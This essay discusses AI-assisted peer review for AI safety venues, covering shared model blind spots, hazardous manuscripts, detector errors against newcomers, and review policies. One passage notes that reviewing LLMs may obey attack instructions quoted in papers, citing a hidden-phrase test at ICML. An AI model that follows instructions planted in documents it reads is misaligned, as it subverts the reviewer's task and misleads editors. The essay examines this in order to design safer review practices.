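If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If all three rely on the same model to find flaws, that figure could be as high as 50%. AI-assisted reviews of the same paper overlap more than other reviews. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so having reviewers use models from different companies may help less than it seems to.

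Shared blind spots could be especially harmful in safety research, because a safety method that works in all but one kind of case may still be dangerous. The Alignment journal also expects its community to use AI heavily. However, the studies of overlap covered general machine learning and other sciences, so their figures may not hold for alignment papers.

### Hazardous and confidential manuscripts

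A safety paper may describe a way to get past a model's safeguards, or an evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Pasting such a paper into a public chatbot breaches confidentiality, as it would for any paper under review, and could also spread dangerous information. If the paper reports a flaw in one company's model, the upload might give a competitor the details before the affected company has fixed the flaw.

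Papers about attacks on LLMs often quote the attacks, and an LLM that reads such a paper may follow the quoted instructions. The hidden-phrase test at ICML worked because models follow instructions they find in a paper. A model's safety filters might also block the dangerous part of the paper, leaving the reviewer with comments on only the rest.

According to the Alignment journal, the general publisher Springer Nature ran automated checks on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025, including one for misuse risk. This shows that a publisher takes the problem seriously, but it isn't evidence that AI-assisted reviewers have leaked hazardous findings, so the case for caution rests on how bad a leak could be.

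### Newcomers and non-native writers

A small field also loses potential contributors when it turns people away. LessWrong nearly bans LLM text from first-time users, and its moderators report receiving many AI-written posts from new users every day, so most rejections of newcomers are probably correct. But if 200 newcomers a year use an LLM to polish their posts within the rules, and a detector wrongly rejects 3% of them, the field turns away six people a year who may have nowhere comparable to publish.

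Established authors have other ways to get their work accepted. One LessWrong moderator offered to let people skip the marked blocks if they messaged the site before publishing and could vouch for an AI-edited post. Nanda could also point to popular earlier work. A newcomer with the same writing process has no such record and may not know whom to ask.

The site advises people who aren't fluent in English to write in their own language and have an LLM translate word for word, without rewriting. It reports that the results usually don't trigger its detectors, which is consistent with the low flagging rates for machine-translated reviews in Saha and colleagues' tests. Someone who writes in rough English and asks an LLM for a fluent version has a harder problem. The rule itself counts a substantial rewrite as LLM output, so a more accurate detector wouldn't help them.

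### Choices for a safety venue

A safety venue can let reviewers use AI for work that someone can check, such as testing code, following a proof or looking up references, and have people judge the argument. The Unjournal's evolving policy, *AI/LLM use in evaluations*, is similar. According to the Alignment journal, the policy encourages extensive checks that would be infeasible by hand and discourages using AI for overall ratings.

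Reviewers should name the model they used rather than just tick a box to disclose AI use. An editor who knows that all three reviewers used Claude can look for another reviewer who works without AI. When a paper criticises a company's model, the venue should keep that company's models out of the assessment, or at least give no weight to their praise. It should also treat the company's employees as having a conflict of interest.

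The Alignment journal is considering giving reviewers a specialist AI report, at about $30 a paper, but only after they have submitted their own first report.

Authors should be able to mark a manuscript as hazardous when they submit it. An editor could then send it only to named reviewers who agree not to use outside AI tools, or give reviewers a model that runs on the venue's own computers. If the published version leaves out dangerous details, the venue can copy METR's practice of stating what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

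It is safer to use a detector score as a reason to read a submission closely than as a reason to reject it. A forum that receives too many posts to read every flagged one closely could still offer newcomers a quick appeal, in which they supply a draft in any language or answer a question about their argument.

A small venue can also pay for careful human reviews. The Alignment journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000, for a total of about $3,000 per paper, or $300,000 a year for 100 papers. At that rate, reviewing ICML's 2026 main track would have cost about $72 million. The journal's founders tried smaller payments, up to $500 per reviewer, at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY. They also paid one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The journal will publish such summaries, usually with the reviewers' names, which gives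 named reviewers a good reason not to leave their judgements to an LLM, because they have to defend them publicly.
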